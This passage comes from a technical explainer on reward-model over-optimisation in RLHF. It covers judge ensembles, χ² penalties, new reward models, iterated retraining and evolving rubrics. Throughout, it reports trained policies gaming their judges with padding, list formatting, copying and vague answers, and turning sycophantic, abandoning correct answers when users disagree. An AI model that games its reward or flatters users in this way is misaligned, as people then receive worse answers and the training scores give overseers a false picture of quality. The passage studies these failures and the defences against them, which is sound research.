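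With best-of-n and up to 12,500 samples per prompt, the ensembles' final gold reward was about 30% higher than a single judge's when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Gold reward did not decline under the worst-case or uncertainty-weighted rules in either setting, but it did decline under the mean when labels were noisy. With PPO and no KL penalty, the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without visibly reducing performance.

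Disagreement among the judges during PPO helps explain the difference between the rules. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy maximised the mean, but only about 20% when disagreement lowered the reward. So the policy trained on the mean moved towards responses that some judges overrated. Using four or five judges gave nearly all the benefit, and the gains persisted with larger judges and more data.

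Yan and colleagues argue that the worst-case rule is so cautious that it tends to produce mediocre policies, and that it depends too much on which judges happen to be in the group. They propose a weighted average of two objectives, one using the judge thought to be most reliable (the main judge) and the other using the worst case. In their toy problem with eight prompts, putting 40% of the weight on the main judge and 60% on the worst case recovered the best policy, which using the main judge alone had failed to do. For language models, they save computation by giving one network several scoring heads. Each head outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the head with the smallest standard deviation supplies the main score.

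### When the judges share a mistake

The setup of the experiment by Coste and colleagues favoured ensembles because reversing labels at random adds noise without biasing the judges towards any particular feature. Human annotators, by contrast, may favour length or flattery in thousands of pairs. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and got less encouraging results.

One study pre-trained T5 models with five random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 judges per size and task. These judges were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less on the preference tasks. Yet two judges with different pre-training seeds disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time.

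Ensembles of judges that differed in pre-training did better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both usually did at least as well as a single judge. In best-of-n on Reddit summaries, with the largest judges, win rates over the starting model were 90% for ensembles that differed in pre-training, 87.3% for those that differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% for single judges. These figures come from the larger T5 evaluator and may be too high for all three. Under reinforcement learning, the evaluator's scores fell during training most often with single judges and least often with ensembles that differed in pre-training. Pre-training five models is far more expensive than fine-tuning one model five times, so few developers could afford the better kind of ensemble at current model sizes.

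Even the more diverse ensembles failed to prevent some faults. When the team trained an assistant for helpfulness, about 50% of its answers were in list format, compared with roughly 8% in the annotators' data. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. When the judges scored factual consistency instead, the summaries became short and left out numbers, since a vague sentence is harder to contradict. Every judge in the ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so the scores gave little sign of a problem.

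These faults had different origins. Annotators slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training exaggerated both. But lists were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the habit of writing them can't have come from a simple preference for lists in the labels. The team's explanation is that ensembles disagree usefully about borderline cases but tend to be overconfident far from their training data, where all members can err in the same direction.

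A calculation shows how quickly a shared error limits the benefit. If each judge's error has a variance of 1, and a fraction s of that variance is common to all of them, the average of k judges has an error variance of

s + (1 − s)/k

If judges share half their error variance, averaging five of them reduces the variance from 1 to 0.6. Adding more judges can't bring it below 0.5.

Sycophancy seems to be an error of this kind. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained judges on Anthropic's HH-RLHF labels and measured how often a Llama-3.1-8B policy abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. The rate was 34% before reinforcement learning and 68% after ordinary PPO. A KL penalty limited it to 54% and an ensemble to 50%, but they also lowered the policy's helpfulness score from 79 to 70 and 67, respectively.

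### Penalising responses the data cover poorly

Pessimism means assuming that a judge is wrong wherever there is little evidence that it is right. An ensemble does this through disagreement. A second approach needs only one judge, and penalises the policy for giving responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is a much harsher penalty for this than KL divergence:

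χ²(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), minus 1

The logarithm in KL divergence shrinks extreme probability ratios. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, one policy gives an answer with an error above a million once in 100,000 answers, while the reference policy does so with probability 10⁻¹⁸. The KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats, but the χ² divergence is about 100 million.

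The χ² divergence also gives a guarantee about the judge. If ε is the judge's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses, then for any policy

average overrating ≤ ε · √(1 + χ²)

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to the judge's error and the ratio π/π₀. It also holds for heavy-tailed errors, as long as their variance is finite.

For best-of-n, 1 + χ² is at most n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2, so the possible overrating grows like √n. The selected answer's score grows far more slowly. Suppose the judge's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and ε is 0.05. At n = 64, the expected score is 2.34 and the overrating is at most 0.28. At n = 10,000, the expected score is only 1.5 higher, at 3.85, but the overrating could be as much as 3.5.

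Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse this trade-off in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* They prove that best-of-n can perform well with the right n but is open to reward hacking when n is large. Their alternative uses the policy that maximises average reward minus (β/2) · χ²:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − c)/β)

Here c is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A response's weight grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds c, whereas under the KL penalty it grows exponentially with reward. The developer draws many responses and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. Drawing more responses only brings the output closer to this fixed policy, so quality doesn't fall as n rises.

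In Gans's example, the χ² penalty does somewhat better than the KL penalty. When both policies have an average proxy reward of about 0.621, the KL policy produces the hack 8% of the time and has a true acceptability of 0.858, compared with 4.5% and 0.878 for the χ² policy. But if the developer sets β below about 0.0004, the χ² policy produces only hacks. The right β depends on the size of the judge's errors, so the developer again needs an independent measure of quality.

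Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) reach the same penalty from another direction in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a judge whose scores have a correlation ρ with true quality under the reference policy. With gains measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, they show that

true gain ≥ [ proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ] / ρ

The judge's score splits into a part that follows true quality and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. The remainder can contribute at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) to the proxy gain, so any gain beyond that must come from true quality.

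Gans's judge has a ρ of 0.88. The χ² policy above has a proxy gain of 0.98 and a χ² divergence of 0.96. The bound guarantees it a true acceptability of at least 0.83, up from 0.743, and the actual figure is 0.878. A policy that gives only the hack has a χ² divergence of 49, which looks much more alarming than its KL divergence of 3.9 nats. For this policy, the bound guarantees a true acceptability of only 0.37, close to the actual 0.40.

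When an agent takes many steps, a small change in behaviour can lead it into entirely new situations. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to the situations the agent ends up in as well as to its choice of actions. This makes no difference when a model gives a single response to a prompt.

Pessimism penalises a brilliant answer that the reference policy almost never gives as heavily as an equally rare hack. It also assumes that the judge was trained on answers like the reference policy's, which is wrong if the annotators compared answers from other models. It offers little protection against the judge's mistakes about common responses. If 20% of the reference policy's answers are flattering, a policy that always flatters has a χ² divergence of only 4 from the reference policy.

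### New kinds of reward model

Some work from 2026 changes the judge itself. An ordinary reward model computes its score from a long list of internal features, any of which may raise or lower it. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, restrict the score to a sum of non-negative terms:

r(x, y) = Σ over k of θₖ(x, y) · Φₖ

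Each θₖ measures how strongly a response shows factor k, and Φₖ is that factor's weight for all responses. Training pushes most of these values towards zero, so that only factors useful across many comparisons keep much influence. The model also learns a distribution for each of θ and Φ, to represent uncertainty about them. This design is intended to reduce the weight of shortcuts such as length. On pairs in which the worse answer was deliberately made longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for a standard judge.

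The team compared the judges using best-of-n selection on 1,000 prompts, with up to 405 samples each, and scored the selected responses with a 7-billion-parameter gold judge. With one of the two base models, the standard judge's own scores rose the most but its choices got the lowest gold scores, while the new judge's choices got the highest. This is fair evidence that the new judge holds up better under selection, at least over a modest range. But the gold judge was trained on the same collection of feedback as the proxies, so any bias they all learned from it would count as quality.

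The human evidence is more limited. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers, each with one answer from a policy trained with the new judge and one from the same model before that training. On average, they preferred the trained policy in 51% of pairs and the original in 31%, with ties in the rest. One expert preferred the original in 42% of pairs and the other in 20%. The comparison suggests that training helped, but it can't show that the new judge produced a better policy than a standard judge would have.

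Huang, Xia and colleagues give the judge access to the policy's internal states, because a judge fixed before training falls out of date as the policy changes. Their method, R2M, adds a layer that takes the policy's last hidden states (the numbers its network computes for each token before choosing the next one) and blends them into the judge's own representation of the response. The judge's representation has most of the weight at first, and the policy's states get more as training goes on.

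After each policy update, R2M also retrains the added layer and the scoring layer, while the rest of the judge stays fixed. It needs no new labels because it treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group as a preferred and a rejected answer. A second term in the loss widens the gaps between scores, which counters the ties that stall training. The main tests of the trained chat policies relied on LLM judges, so they don't establish that people would find the answers better. The training labels also come from the judge's own scores, so if it already overrates padded answers, those answers will tend to be labelled as preferred and the update will reinforce the mistake.

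### Errors that come from the labels

None of these methods can correct a mistake that every judge learned from the same labels. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove this for ensembles. As the number of judges grows, a policy trained on their mean score approaches the policy for the average judge. This is the policy the true reward would have produced if the judges' errors cancel out. If the judges share a bias, the ensemble converges on the biased policy, and adding judges makes that outcome more certain. The team ran no ensemble experiment, but the result agrees with what Eisenstein and colleagues observed.

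The other safeguards have the same weakness. In the earlier flattery example, every accurate judge gives flattering answers a bonus of about 0.3. The mean and worst-case bonuses are therefore also 0.3 and the variance is zero, so no ensemble rule removes the bonus. A KL or χ² penalty slows the spread of flattery but also slows real improvements. Using held-out judgements to choose a stopping point doesn't help either if they come from the same annotators, who will tend to prefer the more flattering of two otherwise equal policies.

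## Retraining the judge on fresh outputs

A developer who can collect new labels can correct the judge's mistakes instead of restricting the policy to keep it from exploiting them. The developer trains the policy for a while, asks annotators to compare its latest answers, retrains the judge on those comparisons, and then resumes training the policy. If the policy has learned to earn high scores by repeating a word, annotators will reject those answers, and the retrained judge will give them low scores.

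Early work on simulated robots and Atari games showed the need to retrain the judge, before researchers applied preference learning to language models. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compared agents whose judges learned from labels gathered throughout training with agents whose judges learned only from labels gathered at the start. With early labels alone, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

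*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) applied the loop to language models. The team added new comparisons to the old ones, trained new judges on the mixture and then trained new policies. They reasoned that a judge can't reliably rank excellent answers if its training data contains few of them, and that a trained policy supplies more. Crowd-workers clearly preferred the resulting models to those trained on the original data alone. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the team typically repeated the loop every week.

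Judges can go out of date quickly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on chat models in production, tested reward models on batches of comparisons collected after their training data. The reward models were right on about 55–60% of pairs from one kind of chat data and 50–55% from another, compared with 50% for guessing on either. A version also trained on the newest batch reached 74% and 67% on that batch. Changes in users or topics, as well as in the policy, could explain some of the drop.

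Retraining more often helps more, but each round requires training a new judge and a new policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) instead updates both models a little at a time as new choices arrive.

### What the single-round curve predicts

In a single round of reinforcement learning, gold reward followed the formula d · (α − β·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and β sets how strongly the curve bends. Gao and colleagues used it to predict the effect of several rounds. If k rounds split a total distance d equally, each covers d/k and adds

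(d/k) · (α − β·log(d/k))

Because log(d/k) = log d − log k, the k rounds together give

d · (α − β·log d) + β·d·log k

The first part is the gold reward from one long round, so retraining adds β·d·log k.

With the earlier values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, a single round peaks at a gold reward of 1.5, when d is 7.4. Covering the same distance in two rounds gives 2.5, in four rounds 3.5 and in eight rounds 4.6. Each doubling adds the same amount, so going from four rounds to eight adds only as much as going from one to two.

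The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same, which means each new judge must be as reliable on the current policy's answers as the first judge was on the starting policy's. It also assumes that the distances add up, as they do if every round moves the policy further in the same direction. Even if both assumptions hold, the formula must fail when the rounds become very short. In this example, if quality is normally distributed, the formula with about 430 rounds would predict higher quality than a perfect judge could achieve at that distance. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down below some minimum distance, but did not measure where.

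Extra rounds leave the α term unchanged, so they don't recover what the policy loses by selecting on noise. If half of each gain in proxy reward comes from the judge's random errors, a new judge with the same number of labels will make new ones, and half of the next gain will come from those. But errors on unfamiliar answers grow as the policy moves away from the judge's training data, and retraining on the policy's current answers brings that distance back to zero. In practice, developers usually add the new labels to the old ones, which can also reduce the noise, but the formula leaves out this benefit.

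### Pooling the data and restarting the policy

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a gold model in place of annotators. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. The team trained a judge with 70 million parameters and optimised a policy with 410 million against it for 6,000 PPO steps, with a very weak KL penalty. They compared three design choices:

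| Choice | Options | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the new judge | Newest comparisons, all comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All comparisons |
| Reward for the policy | Newest judge, mean or minimum of all judges so far, or one judge with their averaged weights | Little difference with small judges |
| Starting point for the policy | Previous policy, a blend of the previous round's first and last policies, or the original reference policy | Reference policy |

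When the team pooled all the comparisons and restarted from the reference policy, the gap between proxy and gold reward shrank with each round. Gold reward became negative beyond about 200 nats in the first round but stayed positive in the fourth under all three ways of choosing the data.

By the fourth round, the pooled judge had four times as many labels as the first judge, so its advantage came partly from having more data. A judge trained only on the newest comparisons had no more labels than the first, yet it also prevented the collapse. This is better evidence that fresh outputs themselves help, although it comes from four runs instead of the usual eight.

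Improvement levelled off after about three rounds, when the judge's scores had come close to the gold scores, leaving less to correct. Some over-optimisation remained in every version. At high KL divergence, the spread of the judge's scores still drifted away from that of the gold scores, which comparing averages can hide. With judges of 160 million parameters, taking the mean or minimum of all the judges' scores worked nearly as well as pooling the data, so the best choice may depend on the judge's size.

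These results don't confirm the formula for k rounds, because the formula describes a policy that continues from where it stopped, and the most successful policies here restarted from the beginning each time.

### Written feedback from a stronger model

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, kept training the same policy from round to round and used written critiques instead of simple comparisons. In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for a human expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned AI alignment experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert model wrote a detailed critique of each answer and scored it out of 100. The judge was another copy of the model being trained, so it was weaker than the expert.

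Training directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 graded answers. It raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, and the team counted these gains as 100%. They then measured how much of each gain a cheaper method could recover:

| Method | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no updates | 8% | 39% |
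| Judge updated through its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Judge fine-tuned on written feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Even the 8% and 39% are somewhat generous, because the team used expert scores to find the best checkpoint before quality declined.

For the prompt updates, the expert model wrote each rubric after seeing ten answers that it and the judge had both graded. In the story task, the team generated 20 rubrics this way and used the three that agreed best with the expert. Every 50 training steps, the expert graded another 100 answers, and if the expert's scores had fallen significantly, the team paused training to generate new rubrics. The team used most of the expert samples to choose rubrics and check for a decline. Later updates added little, and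 for Haiku the updated rubrics did no better than the original prompt.

Fine-tuning taught the judge to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores. For stories, the version that recovered the full gain started with 20,000 graded answers and added 10,000 more every 800 steps. A version that started with 3,000 and added 1,500 every 500 steps recovered about 80% of it.

To test whether the later judges were better, the team restarted training from the original Qwen model against each saved judge. Training against the second- and third-round judges recovered the full gain, but training against the first-round judge, which had been trained only on the original model's stories, did not. All three judges agreed with the expert about equally well on stories close to the original model's, and the later judges' advantage appeared only after several hundred training steps. A test on the original model's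 stories would therefore have missed the improvement. The later judges had also been trained on more graded stories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of fresh ones.

The Haiku experiments give weaker support for repeated updates, because further fine-tuning often failed to bring the judge much closer to the expert. Much of the gain may therefore come from the first batch of feedback.

### Why judges trained only on scores failed sooner

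Ye and Benton also trained a story judge to predict the expert's score without the critique, using as much data as the most successful version had used. After each update, the judge agreed with the expert again, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps.

A likely reason is that a score doesn't show why one story is better than another. If one story gets 70 and another 60, the first may have a more coherent plot, but it may also be longer or have more dialogue. A judge can predict the scores from any of these features, and the policy can then change the ones that don't matter. From a critique that identifies a hole in the plot, the judge can learn what to look for in later stories, even when their style has changed. In another test, judges trained on the written feedback alone did as well as those trained on both the feedback and the scores.

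The score-only judge also differed from the others in giving a score without first writing a critique. Judges trained to reproduce a stronger model's reasoning also held up better in the Meta and Yale experiment, so writing an analysis may explain part of the difference in results.

The team ran each method only once or twice. The expert also evaluated the final results, so a story that exploited its preferences would count as an improvement. Human experts might be less consistent, and their critiques would cost far more.

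### Why over-optimised policies are hard to recover

A better judge can't easily undo damage to the policy. When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of earlier policies helped on average, but the worst runs still did not recover.

They attribute this partly to a loss of variety. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the policy produces. If a damaged policy gives a sound answer once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of eight-sample groups will contain one, so even a perfect judge would rarely have a sound answer to reward.

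Ye and Benton also found it hard to repair the judge at that stage. Once the model had been trained on stories for 350 steps, judges with updated prompts generally agreed with the expert less than they had on the original model's stories. In later rounds, their scores were also close to the top of the scale, which left little room to reward improvement.

Restarting from the reference policy avoids these problems, but it repeats the training and gives up whatever the policy had learned. Stopping before the decline takes less compute, but the developer needs a reliable warning. Ye and Benton needed about 1,000 samples to clearly measure agreement between the judge and the expert, and in some runs the scores the expert gave fell while agreement was still positive.

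### Rubrics that change with the policy

A fixed rubric stops being useful once every answer meets its criteria. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Tencent's WeChat, describes a model that reads a set of the policy's current answers and writes a new rubric for them. A second, fixed model checks each answer against the rubric's yes-or-no criteria, and the reward is the usual weighted share of criteria met.

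The developers train the rubric writer and the policy in turn. Part of the rubric writer's reward is a weighted average, over its criteria, of

p · (1 − p)

where p is the share of answers that meet a criterion. This is zero if all the answers pass or all fail, and highest if half pass. But a criterion such as "contains a semicolon" could also divide the answers in half. Reversing every verdict would leave this part of the reward unchanged too, so it can't show which answers are better. The other part of the reward therefore depends on how well the rubric reproduces the order of seven answers in an existing ranked dataset.

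After one round of training for both the policy and the rubric writer, the team continued training the policy with either the old or the updated rubric writer. The updated one produced larger gains on four open-ended writing benchmarks. In the main comparison, DynamicRubric raised a Qwen3-8B policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 38.5% to 67.1%, while fixed rubrics written by a 235-billion-parameter model raised it to 58.5%. Language models judged these results, so shared preferences could account for some of the gain.

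WeChat also tested a model trained this way in its AI search. Users searched more, spent longer and showed more positive behaviour than users of the previous model, and the new model now serves all AI search traffic. This evidence comes from real users, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the changing rubrics, and people may spend longer with answers that are no more accurate.

Researchers disagree about when to update rubrics. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates them within every training step. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) waits until scores have stayed saturated for some time, and this beat a fixed schedule on all eight tasks tested. The method also checks whether tied answers differ, because a new rubric can't help if the policy has started writing the same answer every time.

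All these methods react to what the policy has already done. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead simulates attempts to exploit a rubric before training begins and repairs the weaknesses it finds.

DynamicRubric adapts its rubrics to new answers, but in the main experiments it learns which answers are better only from the old ranked dataset, not from new human judgements. In production, WeChat refreshes that data so the rubrics can follow changing goals.

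### When retraining reinforces a mistake

The policy's answers become the judge's next training data, so a bad policy can also produce a worse judge. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) simulated this in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, with every label correct. The judge was a small neural network that learned from recent outputs. The policy first moved towards the best output, then drifted away as it exploited the judge's errors. This was most likely when the judge was too small to represent true quality, and a larger judge helped considerably.

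Their remedy makes the policy take account of how its outputs will change the judge. In the simplest practical version, the developer adds a multiple of this correction to a response's reward:

newest judge's score − previous judge's score

If retraining has just lowered a response's score, the previous judge probably overrated it, and the newest one may still do so. The correction therefore makes the policy less likely to learn that response. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with a language model judging the contests, a version for pairwise comparisons won 242 contests against ordinary iterated training, lost 201 and tied 374. A version that could consult the source of the preference labels when choosing responses won 440 and lost 256. Only the first version is one a developer could actually use, and its advantage was small.

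### When the annotators are wrong

Fresh labels can't correct an error that annotators keep making. In the earlier flattery example, an accurate judge gives flattering answers a bonus of about 0.3. If the same people label a new set of answers, the new judge will give flattery the same bonus.

Repeated rounds can make the problem worse. If each round starts from the previous policy and measures KL divergence from there, the odds of a flattering answer grow by a factor of exp(0.3/β) per round, where β is the KL coefficient. At β = 1, a policy that starts with 20% flattering answers reaches 25% after one round, 45% after four and 83% after ten. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1. If the developer instead restarts from the reference policy each time, the share is 25% after every round.

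The new comparisons also become less informative about flattery. When 83% of answers flatter the user, about 69% of random pairs contain two flattering answers. Even if the developer then teaches annotators to ignore flattery, only 28% of the new pairs will contain one answer that flatters and one that doesn't.

Concentrating human effort on difficult cases doesn't necessarily help. In *RLTHF* (2025), people label the examples a model finds hardest. In existing datasets, wrong human labels tend to be mixed in with these examples, so the errors can carry over into later rounds. The researchers reversed the labels that a model disagreed with, 25% of them in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of Reddit summaries. After DPO training, win rates over the starting model rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on the summaries. This suggests that the reversals corrected more labels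 than they spoiled, but this method can't find errors that the model has itself learned to make.

To correct a shared error, annotators need information they didn't have before, such as how the purchase turned out in the earlier shopping experiment.
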